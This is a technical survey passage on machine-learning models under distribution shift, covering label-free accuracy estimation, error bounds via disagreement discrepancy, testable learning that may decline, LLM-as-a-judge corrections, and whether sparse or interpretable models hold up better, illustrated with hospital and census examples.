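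The estimated pneumonia rate depends heavily on which kind of shift the analyst assumes. Suppose the analyst sees only that the model flagged 5 percent of images. Under label shift, 8.3 percent of patients have pneumonia. Under covariate shift, a flagged patient has the same 60 percent chance of pneumonia as in August, and the rate is 3.0 percent. If the clinic has bought a new X-ray machine whose images cause false flags, the rate may still be 0.1 percent. The number of flags fits all three explanations equally well, but a few diagnoses would distinguish them. Among 20 flagged patients, a doctor should find pneumonia in nearly all under label shift, about 12 under covariate shift, and probably none if the new machine caused the flags.

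## Checking a model on new inputs without labels

A doctor who examines 20 flagged patients can tell a pneumonia epidemic from a faulty X-ray machine. Often, though, staff at the new hospital want to know whether the model still works there before anyone has examined the patients, when they have thousands of records but no outcomes.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that no method can estimate a model's accuracy on new inputs without labels for every shift. Even someone who knows the training distribution and the new input distribution exactly can determine an arbitrary model's accuracy only if an assumption about the shift fixes how correct labels depend on inputs. Knowing that dependence also means knowing the best possible model, so estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best predictor.

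For example, the pneumonia model's error rate on the same January X-rays would be 3.3 percent under label shift, 2.0 percent under covariate shift, and about 5 percent if a new machine caused the extra flags.

### Counting the doubtful cases

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer, but their average confidence is a poor estimate of accuracy because networks are often too confident on unfamiliar data. Garg and colleagues instead propose *average thresholded confidence*, which estimates accuracy using a threshold on confidence.

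1. Run the model on 10,000 home records that have known outcomes and count the mistakes. Suppose there are 500.
2. Find the confidence below which exactly 500 of these records fall. Suppose it is 0.62.
3. Run the model on 10,000 new records and count those below 0.62. If there are 900, the estimated error rate is 9 percent.

The number of records below the threshold has to match the number of errors at both the original hospital and the new one, but those records needn't be the ones the model gets wrong.

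The average gap between estimated and true accuracy was 0.4 to 5.8 percentage points on most of the datasets that Garg and colleagues tried, including corrupted photographs, satellite images from later years and product reviews. The gap was larger, 7 to 18 points, on four datasets where the new data contained unfamiliar members of a familiar category, as when a model that learned "dog" from spaniels and terriers is tested on greyhounds. Using the model's average confidence as the accuracy estimate gave errors of 22 to 30 points on the same four datasets.

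A toy model in the paper, given here with round numbers, helps explain when the method works. Each patient has a reading that truly indicates whether they have sepsis, and its strength is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across patients. Each patient also has an irrelevant marker, such as the brand of the monitor, which usually matches the right answer at the home hospital. The model's score is the strength plus 2 if the marker points to the right answer, or minus 2 if it points to the wrong one. The model is right when the score is positive, and its confidence depends only on the size of the score, not its sign.

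| | Home hospital | Second hospital | Third hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the reading | 0 to 10 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 2 |
| Patients with a misleading marker | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| True error | 5% | 9% | 45% |
| Estimated error | 5% (by design) | 9% | 22.5% |

At the first hospital, the model is wrong about the fifth of misled patients whose strength is below 2, and their scores lie between −2 and 0. The threshold on the score's absolute value is 1, because a fifth of misled patients also have scores between −1 and 1. The two groups are not identical, but they are the same size, including at the second hospital, where the marker misleads more often.

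The third hospital sees only mild cases. The model is now wrong about every misled patient. Half of them have scores between −2 and −1, which puts the model's confidence above the threshold, so the estimate counts none of these errors. Both moves are covariate shifts, since the reading determines the answer everywhere. Garg and colleagues prove that their method is exact for the first kind of change, and they point out that it overrates accuracy when the range of the informative reading shrinks. A hospital can't tell from confidences alone which change has occurred.

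### Lines through many models

Other estimates rely on a pattern across models. Miller and colleagues reported in 2021 that, for many shifts, different models' accuracies before and after the shift fall close to a straight line when suitably rescaled, a pattern known as *accuracy on the line*. Researchers can use this line to estimate a new model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before it, but they need labels from the shifted data to fit the line.

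Baek and colleagues proposed a way around this in 2022. They used the *agreement* between two networks, the share of inputs on which both give the same answer, which can be measured without labels. They found that when networks' accuracies follow a line, the agreements between pairs of networks follow nearly the same line. Suppose, ignoring the rescaling, that pairs agreeing on 90 percent of home cases agree on 80 percent of new ones, and pairs agreeing on 95 percent of home cases agree on 88 percent of new ones. The line through these points has a slope of 1.6, so a model with 93 percent accuracy at home should have about 85 percent at the new hospital.

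The lines describe past shifts, and a line that fits one kind of shift may not fit another. Garg and colleagues tested this with a different statistic, the drop in a model's average confidence. They fitted a line relating this statistic to accuracy on shifts that kept the same subcategories of animals, then used it on shifts with new subcategories. The line reduced the average gap from 24 points to 13, but average thresholded confidence had a gap of 10 without one.

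*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) points out that agreement may rise even when the predictions are consistently wrong. Two networks that both learned to rely on the brand of the monitor will agree and make the same mistakes. Garg and colleagues also tried a simpler estimate that takes the disagreement between two networks as the error rate. It was off by 5 points on naturally shifted CIFAR-10 photographs and by 21 to 30 points on the datasets with new subcategories.

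### Optimism when the shift is large

*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) tested average thresholded confidence on 11 image datasets covering everyday objects, satellite pictures and tumour tissue. The method overestimated accuracy in 71 percent of cases, by 8 points on average. Some overestimates are expected, since even an unbiased estimate would be too high about half the time. The more serious problem is that the gap grew as true accuracy fell, so the estimate is least reliable for the hospitals where the model does worst.

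A crude remedy is to subtract a safety margin from every accuracy estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg held out each dataset in turn and used the others to choose a margin intended to make estimates safe 95 percent of the time. On the held-out datasets, the estimates were safe in 94 percent of cases, but the rest were too optimistic by 9 points on average. The margin is justified only by this record, so it depends on the next shift resembling those in the datasets.

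### A critic in place of the correct answers

Rosenfeld and Garg's own method gives an upper limit on the error instead of a best guess. A model's error rate is the frequency with which it disagrees with the correct answers. For a model $h$ and any other function $g$, they define the *disagreement discrepancy* as

$$\Delta(h,g) = \Pr_{\text{dep}}[h(x)\ne g(x)] - \Pr_{\text{train}}[h(x)\ne g(x)].$$

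If $y^*$ is the function that gives the correct answer to every input, then

$$R_{\text{dep}}(h) = R_{\text{train}}(h) + \Delta(h, y^*).$$

This equation is true by definition, but nobody can calculate the last term without outcomes from the new hospital. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore replace $y^*$ with a function they can find. They train a second classifier, the *critic* $h'$, to agree with the model on training inputs and disagree with it on new ones. This training compares the critic only with the model, so it doesn't require correct answers for the new inputs.

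If the critic happened to be the truth, the model's error would rise by $\Delta(h,h')$ after the shift. The key assumption is that the truth is no worse for the model than the critic is, or $\Delta(h,y^*) \le \Delta(h,h')$. Under this assumption, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R_{\text{dep}}(h) \;\le\; \hat R_{\text{train}}(h) + \hat\Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{train}}+4n_{\text{dep}})\ln(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{train}}\,n_{\text{dep}}}}.$$

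The hats mark values measured on held-out samples of $n_{\text{train}}$ labelled training cases and $n_{\text{dep}}$ unlabelled new ones. The last term comes from Hoeffding's inequality. The factor of 4 appears because each training case counts towards both the error and the disagreement, so it can raise or lower the sum by one unit instead of only raising it.

Suppose a model errs on 10 percent of training cases, and the critic disagrees with it on 5 percent of training inputs and 35 percent of new ones. The discrepancy is 30 points. With 10,000 training inputs, 10,000 new inputs and 99 percent confidence, the sampling term is 3.4 points. The bound on the error after the shift is $10 + 30 + 3.4 = 43.4$ percent.

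The critic has to be simple, because an unrestricted one could disagree with the model on every new input, and the bound would always be vacuous. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear critics, which compute weighted sums of either the *features* in the network's last hidden layer or the *logits*, the final scores the network assigns to the possible answers.

The search for the critic also has to succeed, because if it finds too little disagreement, the bound will be too low. Rosenfeld and Garg designed a new training objective to improve this search. Critics trained with it had an average discrepancy of 33 points on held-out data, compared with 17 for an objective from earlier work.

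### Why the bound is only almost provable

Without the assumption, the divergence bound on photos of cats and dogs was 100 percent, even for a network that had learned "cat" perfectly, because the bound allowed for the rule "cat XOR yellow pixel".

A linear critic can't represent that rule. If its inputs are a cat score and the pixel's colour, it can move its cut-off for yellow-pixel photos until it classifies them all as cats. It then disagrees with the model on all the dogs, which are half the photos, so the bound is 50 percent plus the sampling term. If the critic's only inputs are the logits, and the network ignores the pixel, the shift doesn't change the distribution of the logits. No critic can then disagree with the model more often on the new photos than on the old ones, so the bound is just the sampling term.

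Neither bound holds in the absurd case where a yellow pixel reverses the right answer. The data would be the same in that case, so the assumption has to exclude it. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that any bound of this kind needs an assumption, which is why they call theirs "almost" provable. They also note that their assumption is equivalent to the bound, apart from sampling error, so the theorem restates the bound rather than deriving it from something weaker. The claim that the error is below 43 percent becomes the claim that the truth is no worse for the model than the worst simple critic, which people may find easier to judge.

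Rosenfeld and Garg give two arguments for the assumption. The correct answers aren't chosen to make a particular model fail, so the truth should rarely be the worst case. Earlier experiments also suggest that a linear rule on a network's features can remain accurate under large shifts. In an earlier version of the paper, they argue that if every reasonably simple rule that fits the training data implies a low error, then a low error is more likely than a very complicated truth. Goodman's objection applies to this preference for simplicity, with the network's features as the language in which a rule counts as simple or complicated.

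The assumption did well in their experiments.

| Method | Cases where the true error stayed within the estimate | Average gap between estimated and true accuracy | Average excess of the error when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average thresholded confidence | 28.9% | 6.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Critic on logits | 98.9% | 14.9 points | 0.1 points |
| Critic on features | 100% | 28.1 points | none |
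| Critic on logits, after domain-adversarial training | 75.0% | 9.5 points | 4.8 points |

The bounds used 99 percent confidence, so the 98.9 percent in the second row is about what the theorem guarantees if the assumption always holds. However, the bounds in that row are much looser. With a critic on features, the bound was off by 28 points on average, which might well lead a hospital to reject a good model.

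Rosenfeld and Garg predicted the failures in the last row. *Domain-adversarial* training pushes a network towards features from which no classifier can tell training inputs from new ones. If a critic had a discrepancy of 30 points, a classifier that guessed "new" wherever the critic and the model disagree would tell them apart with 65 percent accuracy. Training that removes every such classifier therefore also removes every strong critic, whether or not the model is accurate.

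The earlier example in which a transformation made two hospitals' values look identical is an extreme case. The model made no mistakes at the original hospital and got every case wrong at the new one. Any critic that uses only the transformed values disagrees with the model equally often at both hospitals, so with 10,000 records from each, the bound on the model's error at the new hospital is 3.4 percent, even though the true error is 100 percent.

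Users can sometimes test the assumption once outcomes arrive. If the measured error is far enough below the bound, the assumption must have held, except with a small probability. In the worked example, an observed error below 32.6 percent would be enough, with a one-in-a-million chance of being misled. Rosenfeld and Garg applied this test to the shifts with at least 500 new examples, leaving out those with domain-adversarial training. It confirmed the assumption for 56 percent of them with critics on features and for 26 percent with critics on logits. The remaining cases were inconclusive, and none gave evidence that the assumption was false. A hospital that has these outcomes can measure the error directly, so the confirmations are useful mainly as a track record for the next shift.

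Unlabelled data give a weaker hint in advance. When Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critic too severely, its agreement with the model on training inputs rose slowly and unevenly during training. They based a score on this pattern and used it to choose more restricted critics. Accepting lower scores reduced the average gap from 15 points to 10, but it also reduced the share of valid bounds from 99 to 73 percent.

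### Learners that may decline

Another way to get a guarantee is to let the method decline to answer. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines a learner that receives labelled training data and unlabelled new inputs. It either declines, or accepts and outputs a classifier. The learner must meet two conditions, each with high probability.

- *Soundness:* if the learner accepts, its classifier has a low error on the deployment distribution.
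- *Completeness:* if the inputs have the same distribution in training and deployment, the learner accepts.

Without the second condition, a learner that always declined would qualify, since it would never certify anything false. Soundness must hold for every distribution of new inputs, with no limit on the density ratio and no requirement that the training and new distributions overlap.

Suppose a patient has sepsis exactly when a blood reading exceeds some unknown cut-off, and the cut-off is the same at both hospitals. In the home data, the highest reading without sepsis is 2.31 and the lowest with sepsis is 2.34. Any cut-off in this gap fits the data, and two such cut-offs can disagree only about patients whose readings fall in it. If 10 of the new hospital's 10,000 patients have such readings, the learner picks a cut-off in the gap and accepts. Its error at the new hospital is then at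 most 0.1 percent plus a sampling margin of 1.4 percentage points. If 1,200 patients have readings in the gap, the learner declines.

The certificate holds even if all the new patients have readings far above anything in the home data, but it depends on the assumption that the formula is right. A physicist makes the same kind of assumption when extrapolating with the law of falling bodies. In the earlier example with odd and even blood values, the learner would accept and certify an error of about 1 percent. That is correct if no new patient has sepsis but badly wrong if they all do, because then no single cut-off is right at both hospitals.

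Declining for the whole hospital is wasteful when the model's predictions are doubtful for only some patients. In PQ learning, a related framework, the learner outputs a classifier and a region in which to trust it. The classifier must make few errors on new inputs inside the region, and the region must contain all but a few training inputs. The hospital could then use the model for 8,800 patients and send the 1,200 in the gap to a doctor. Klivans and colleagues prove that any PQ learner can be used to build a learner that accepts or declines.

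### Comparing averages when there are many measurements

With dozens of measurements, the region where plausible rules disagree can cover nearly all new patients, even when the rules barely differ on the home data. A more general method by Klivans and colleagues compares *moments*, which are averages of products of measurements, such as the average of age times pulse.

Suppose two rules compute scores from one measurement $x$, and the difference between the scores is $a + bx$. The average squared difference is

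$$a^2 + 2ab\,\mathbb{E}[x] + b^2\,\mathbb{E}[x^2].$$

If the averages of $x$ and $x^2$ are the same at both hospitals, the two scores are as close at the new hospital as they were at home. For higher-degree polynomial scores, the learner has to compare more of these averages, called moments. If some of them differ noticeably, it declines to predict. Otherwise it fits a polynomial to the home data and predicts from its sign. The proof also requires that low-degree polynomials closely approximate the true rule from above and below. The comparison soon takes a lot of computation, since 100 measurements and products of up to four of them give about 4.6 million averages.

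The resulting algorithms cover several familiar classes of rules. Here $d$ is the number of measurements and $\epsilon$ is the permitted error.

| Class of rules | Distribution of training inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score with its cut-off at the centre of the data | standardised, of a broad bell-like family | polynomial in $d$ and $1/\epsilon$ |
| Linear score with any cut-off, perfect in both places | standard bell curve in every direction | $d^{O(\log(1/\epsilon))}$ |
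| Several linear cut-offs that must all hold ($\ell$ of them) | the same, or independent fair coin flips | $d^{\tilde O(\ell^6/\epsilon^2)}$ |
| Decision tree of size $s$ | independent fair coin flips | $d^{O(\log(s/\epsilon))}$ |

These conditions on the training inputs are strong. Hospital measurements are neither fair coin flips nor independent, and most don't follow a standard bell curve. But a hospital can examine these conditions in its own data, which it can't do for an assumption about unseen outcomes. For linear scores, Klivans and colleagues describe how the learner could include such a check.

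Some natural classes of rules require too many examples to be practical. A *monotone* rule is one in which changing an answer from "no" to "yes" never lowers the prediction, as a doctor might expect of a list of symptoms. Klivans and colleagues prove that for these rules, the learner needs at least $2^{0.04d}$ examples from one of the two distributions once the number of inputs, $d$, is large. If the bound already holds at 1,000 symptoms, the learner would need data from at least a trillion patients. Learning such rules without a certificate for shifted data takes far fewer examples.

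### What declining cannot detect

The option to decline protects against shifts that show up in the inputs, but Klivans and colleagues prove that it can't when only the correct answers change. Suppose the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals, but every correct answer is reversed at the new one. The learner's data look just as they would without a shift, so the completeness condition requires it to accept with high probability, even though a classifier that is right about nearly all home patients will be wrong about nearly all new ones.

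In this example, the joint error $\lambda$ from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues' bound is 100 percent, because any rule that is right at one hospital is wrong at the other. By the theorem, if a class contains the opposite of each of its rules, no learner can guarantee an error much below $\lambda$. Klivans and colleagues call the example contrived, but a milder version is realistic. When the definition of sepsis changed, no comparison of charts would have given a learner a reason to decline.

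Their guarantees therefore either assume that $\lambda$ is zero or include it in the bound. The general theorem for moment matching bounds the error by $32\lambda + \epsilon$, which is vacuous once the joint error $\lambda$ exceeds about 3 percent. The older divergence gives a bound of $2\lambda + \epsilon$, but all known algorithms for computing that divergence take exponential time, even for linear scores and decision trees.

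In *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) extended the method to neural networks that predict numbers. They describe their algorithms as the first provably efficient ones for this problem. If the learner accepts, its root-mean-square error is at most the lowest training error of any network in the class, plus $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$. The networks can have any fixed number of layers and many kinds of units, including ReLUs.

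The condition on training inputs is milder than before, requiring only that extreme values be sufficiently rare. New inputs may follow any distribution. The answers need a restriction even at the new hospital, because an enormous value that occurs once in a million cases can dominate the average squared error without appearing in any sample. Chandrasekaran and colleagues prove that some restriction of this kind is necessary.

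"Efficient" here describes how the running time grows, and it applies best to small networks. For one hidden layer of smooth units and inputs within a fixed range, the running time is polynomial. For general networks with $k$ units in the first hidden layer and depth $t$, it is 2 raised to a power that includes a factor of about $k^{1.5}\,2^{t-1}/\epsilon$. With 100 units, depth 3 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that factor is 40,000 before constants. The algorithm also fits its own predictor, so it doesn't certify a network someone else has trained.

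A hospital can still use a certified predictor to check a black box from a vendor. Wherever the black box is wrong, either it disagrees with the certified predictor or the certified predictor is wrong too. If the certified predictor is guaranteed to err on at most 2 percent of new patients, and the black box disagrees with it on 4 percent, then the black box errs on at most 6 percent, apart from sampling error. The hospital can count disagreements without knowing any patient outcomes. The certificate still assumes that some rule in a small class is right, or nearly right, at both hospitals. If it is, the hospital may not need the black box.

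### Language models without answer keys

Researchers have recently applied similar ideas to language models, whose users rarely supply correct answers. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) trains a small predictor on a few benchmarks with known answers. The predictor uses the model's uncertainty about each token to estimate whether the final answer is right. Averaging these estimates gives an estimate of the model's accuracy on mathematics and science benchmarks outside the predictor's training data. One of the training sets combines school word problems with olympiad problems, presumably so that most other benchmarks lie between the two in difficulty. The approach assumes that a given pattern of uncertainty indicates the same chance of a correct answer on new questions as on the training benchmarks.

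*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests such an assumption. Its method adjusts a reasoning model's confidence without labels and has a distribution-free guarantee, but according to the paper, the guarantee does not hold under distribution shift. In experiments that adjusted confidence on some groups of languages and tested it on others, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. But a variant that did well without a shift did worse than the raw probabilities when tested on different mathematics datasets. The relation between token probability and agreement seems to change from one dataset to another.

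A model may also be unable to detect some differences between old and new text. For example, two hospitals might both use the word "stable" in discharge notes but apply it to patients with different risks. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) argues that existing corrections account only for the part of a shift that a model can detect in the text, and derives a bound with a term for the hidden part. An analyst can work out how strong the hidden variables are once correct answers from the new distribution are available.

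Many developers now use a second language model to grade the first, which produces labels cheaply but with some mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction that works like the estimate of the pneumonia rate from the number of flags. Suppose people check a sample of answers and find that the grader accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. If it accepts 55 percent of answers to new questions, the estimated accuracy is $(55-20)/(90-20)$, or 50 percent. The estimate remains unbiased when the accuracy of the answers changes, as long as the grader's two acceptance rates stay the same. Most of the other estimators the paper compares become biased.

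Those rates may change if the new questions are harder to grade. If the grader now accepts 40 percent of wrong answers, the same 55 percent corresponds to a true accuracy of 30 percent, and the grader's output would not show this. A person who grades 100 of the new answers, chosen at random, would find about 30 right. The margin of error at that sample size is 13.6 points, small enough to rule out a true accuracy of 50 percent.

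## Whether interpretable models hold up better when inputs change

Grading 100 new answers shows how often a model fails now, even if the model is a black box. Another common response to distribution shift is to replace the black box with a model that people can read. Supporters claim that an interpretable model makes fewer errors after a shift and, separately, that its errors are easier to foresee, because people can work out what it will do with an unfamiliar patient. The straight line fitted to a square law matches the second claim but not the first. It was badly wrong outside its data, but anyone who knew the square law could have calculated the error in advance from the line's two constants.

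### Rules that use few features

Theory supports the first claim for one particular kind of simplicity. A rule is *sparse* if it uses only a few of the recorded features. In the theorem of Aaronson and colleagues, there are $n$ features and the true answer depends on at most $k$ of them. The learner may pick any rule that uses at most $k$ features and makes no mistakes on $m$ training examples. Suppose that

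$$m \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d + k\ln n}{\epsilon}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the rules available for any fixed choice of $k$ features and $C$ is a constant. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every such rule has an error rate of at most $\epsilon$. This holds on the training distribution and on any deployment distribution that matches it on the features that the rule or the truth uses. The other features can change in any way at all.

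The term $k\ln n$ accounts for not knowing in advance which features matter, and it is small. Suppose the home hospital considers points scores that use five of 100 yes-or-no items, with zero to five points for each and a fixed threshold. There are about 590 billion such scores. For rules that make no training mistakes, the counting argument for finite classes limits the error to $(\ln N + \ln(1/\delta))/m$. With 10,000 records and 95 percent confidence, that is 0.30 percent. If the hospital chooses from 10,000 items instead of 100, the limit rises only to 0.53 percent.

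Whether the rule is wrong about a patient depends only on the features the rule uses and the features that determine the correct answer. Its error rate therefore depends only on the joint distribution of those features, meaning how often each combination of their values occurs. If that distribution is the same at the new hospital, the error rate is too.

A weaker version lets the relevant features shift. It concerns groups of patients that are defined by those features and make up at least a share $\epsilon$ of new admissions. If every such group is at least $r$ times as frequent at the original hospital as at the new one, the same guarantee holds with roughly $1/r$ times as many training records. This is the earlier cap on the density ratio, restricted to the relevant features. In the example with 100 slightly shifted measurements, the restriction lowers the largest ratio from 83 million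 to 6.2 if only ten of them matter.

If no sparse rule is perfect, the error is at most $(\text{opt} + \lambda)/r + \epsilon$, where "opt" is the lowest training error of any sparse rule and $\lambda$ is the joint error from the divergence bound. In the example with four rules based on age group, opt is 5 percent and $\lambda$ is 14 percent. The best rule predicts sepsis for nobody, so it uses no features, $r$ is 1, and the bound is 19 percent plus $\epsilon$. The divergence bound was 59 percent, and the actual error was 9 percent. Calculating $\lambda$ still requires outcomes from the new hospital.

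The number of features a rule uses depends on how the inputs are represented. If someone replaced each patient's measurements with weighted sums of all of them, a rule that had used two measurements would now seem to use every one. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to rules that depend on a few weighted sums of the inputs, as a neural network with a narrow first layer does. These sums must have the same joint distribution in both places. The number of examples needed now grows in proportion to $n$ instead of its logarithm, and for some classes of rules no proof can avoid that. For a colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels, $n$ is about 150,000. The theorem also has to restrict how a rule combines the sums, because even one fixed combining function can fit any labels if it has infinitely many steps.

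### Features that nobody can read off

A sparse model shows which features it uses, so the new hospital can compare their joint distribution with the home hospital's using unlabelled records. The theorem also requires the distributions to match on the features that the true outcome depends on, which aren't listed anywhere.

Suppose sepsis depends only on lactate. At the home hospital a tenth of patients have high lactate, and they are exactly the patients with a fast pulse. A rule that uses only pulse makes no mistakes there. At the new hospital a tenth of patients have a fast pulse and a tenth have high lactate, but no patient has both. The distribution of pulse, the only feature in the model, hasn't changed, but the rule misclassifies 20 percent of patients.

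The hospital could instead compare the joint distribution of all its measurements, but it would find differences between almost any two hospitals and wouldn't know which differences matter. A doctor who insists on including lactate knows from medicine that it matters. A short list of features makes it easier to ask the doctor what is missing, but the answer doesn't come from the model or its training data.

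### Income in California and Texas

Aaronson and colleagues studied the effect of sparsity using US census survey data. They trained logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of inputs into a probability, to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. The training data came from California and the test data from Texas. Giving every category its own yes-or-no column produced 711 columns, of which only 287 came from the features usually chosen for this task. A penalty on the coefficients controlled how many columns a model used. Each score below is the mean of the accuracies for people above and below \$50,000, averaged over five random splits of the Californian data.

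| Columns used | Accuracy on held-out Californians | Accuracy on Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Going from 102 columns to 702 barely changed accuracy in California but lowered it by 9.5 points in Texas. All of these models are linear, so linearity alone didn't prevent the drop. The model in the last row has only 30 more columns than the one above it but is 5.6 points less accurate in Texas. The penalty on its coefficients is also 200 times weaker, so larger coefficients probably caused some of the drop. Using fewer than 100 columns lowered accuracy in both states and didn't narrow the gap between them.

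A developer who had no outcome data from Texas and chose the number of columns by accuracy in California would have picked about 450 and scored 86.2 percent in Texas, only 0.6 points below the best. Aaronson and colleagues describe the result as an association. They compared the two states one feature at a time, but the theorem requires the features to match jointly. They also could not observe which features the outcome actually depends on.

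### Simple and complex models on shifted tables

Wider comparisons have had mixed results, though the most recent favours the interpretable model. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) compared an *additive model* with LightGBM, which adds up the outputs of many decision trees. The additive model's prediction is a sum of one curve for each input and one surface for each pair of inputs, all of which a person can plot. To create a shift, a search procedure removed the region of each dataset that another model predicted worst when trained on the rest. The additive model and LightGBM then trained on the remaining data and predicted the missing region.

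The additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. On average, its $R^2$ fell by 0.25 less, with a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.49. Dimitriadis and colleagues offer an explanation similar to the sparsity theorem. An additive model uses measurements only in pairs, and each pair may resemble the training data even when the patient's full set of measurements does not.

Two datasets supply about 60 percent of the additive model's total advantage, and its median advantage is 0.12. The average depends even more on which datasets were left out. Dimitriadis and colleagues excluded those on which both models had a negative $R^2$, meaning that both did worse than predicting the average for every case. On two of these, both about computer activity, LightGBM scored −5.7 and −5.5, and the additive model scored −111 and −232. Including these two would turn the average advantage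 of 0.25 into a disadvantage of 13.6. Leaving them out is reasonable when the question is which model generalises better, since neither did. For someone who wants a limit on error, they are the most important results in the study. The additive model probably did so much worse because its curves and their products can go far beyond any value in the data, while LightGBM's trees can only add up constants learned in training.

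The additive model is also less readable than its name suggests. With 50 inputs it has 1,225 surfaces, one for each pair of inputs, and Dimitriadis and colleagues found that some of them bend sharply where there were no data.

In another benchmark, simpler models held up no better than complex ones. Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026), in *INCONVENIENT*, distorted the training data and kept the test population fixed. From 200 datasets, their algorithm picked about 15,500 unrepresentative training samples in which a chosen feature's effect was exaggerated, weakened or reversed. All seven kinds of model got much worse, and on numerical predictions their $R^2$ fell by 0.35 to 0.45 on average. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, had one of the largest drops, from 0.52 to about 0.10.

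The benchmark may be especially hard for linear models, because the algorithm chose samples by their effect on a linear model's coefficients and kept only those that did substantial damage. But Rezaeimanesh and colleagues' explanation for the failure doesn't depend on those choices. A biased sample is internally consistent, and the validation data come from the same sample, so neither a simple method nor a complex one can detect the mistake from it.

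Smaller results from 2026 point in different directions:

- Nine large pretrained models for tables all did worse after real shifts in Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*. Those that were more accurate before the shift tended to be more accurate after it. If the pattern extends to simple models, which the study did not include, giving up accuracy at home for simplicity would cost accuracy elsewhere too.
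- In an experiment on gene activity in cells, *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift* (2026), linear models and boosted trees both predicted poorly when they learned from day 2 and faced day 7.
- For school admissions, *Capacity Constraints Make Admissions Processes Less Predictable* (2026) found that logistic regression withstood a shift in applicants' grades while other methods became brittle. The paper credits the model's shape, in which a better grade always raises the predicted chance of admission. A designer can impose a similar restriction on models that nobody can read.

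Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, work out a case that helps explain the disagreement. Suppose the best prediction at each hospital is a linear part, the same at both, plus a nonlinear part. At the new hospital, the nonlinear part is $c$ times what it was at home. A flexible model that learned the home relation perfectly keeps the whole nonlinear part, and a linear model drops it. Apart from noise, and measured in units of the home nonlinear part's average square, their squared errors at the new hospital are

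$$\text{flexible: } (1-c)^2, \qquad \text{linear: } c^2.$$

The linear model has the lower error at the new hospital if less than half of the nonlinear part still holds there. With $c = 0.4$, the linear model's error is 0.16 and the other model's is 0.36. With $c = 0.6$, the two errors swap. This result assumes that the inputs have the same distribution at both hospitals and that the linear part stays the same. INCONVENIENT deliberately broke the second assumption. Which model has the lower error therefore depends on which part of the relation the shift changes, and the home hospital's records don't contain that information.

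### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known argument for readable models appears in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), which describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate model. Another method produced readable rules from the same data, and one rule was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying.

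The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The researchers decided not to use the neural network, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to records of about 14,000 pneumonia patients. The model was about as accurate as the best black-box models they tried. Its plots showed the asthma effect and similar effects for chest pain and heart disease. A doctor could delete or redraw each effect without retraining the model.

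The asthma rule would have passed a held-out test, and an error bound for the training distribution would have been correct. The danger came from how hospitals meant to use the prediction. If they sent asthma patients home because their predicted risk was low, those patients would lose the treatment that had kept it low. Using the model would therefore change the relation between inputs and outcomes, and comparing patient records before the launch could not reveal that change. Doctors could foresee the failure because they could read the rule and knew that asthma is dangerous.

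Many wrong effects are harder to spot than the asthma rule. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues gave a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the coefficients from 300 of their distorted samples and asked which looked most suspicious. Its top five picks included 37 percent of the five coefficients that had changed most, compared with 17 percent for random guesses. A doctor might do better in her own field, but the test suggests that a reviewer with general knowledge will accept many distorted coefficients as plausible.

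### The largest gap from a trusted model

Inspection by eye can miss things, so Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, turned part of it into a calculation. They compare the model $f$ with a reference model $f_0$ that people already trust, such as a risk score that doctors have used for decades. The *maximum deviation* is

$$\max_{x \in \mathcal{C}} D\big(f(x), f_0(x)\big),$$

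where $D$ measures the gap between two outputs and $\mathcal{C}$, the certification set, contains every input that the model might conceivably meet. The set includes improbable cases, such as a body temperature of 27°C. Like any claim about every input in a set, the maximum stays valid under shifts within that set.

For simple models the calculation is exact and fast. Suppose a new score gives 2 points for a fast pulse, 1 for age over 65 and 3 for high lactate, and the trusted score gives 2, 2 and 1. The differences are 0, −1 and +2. The new score exceeds the trusted one by at most 2 points, for younger patients with high lactate, and falls below it by at most 1, for older patients with normal lactate. With 30 such items, 30 subtractions would be enough to find these limits across more than a billion combinations.

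Additive models work the same way, one input at a time, if the certification set allows each input to vary independently. Such a set also contains combinations of inputs that no patient could have, and the worst case may be one of them. For two decision trees, comparing each final branch of one with the overlapping final branches of the other is enough, so trees with 20 and 10 final branches need at most 200 comparisons.

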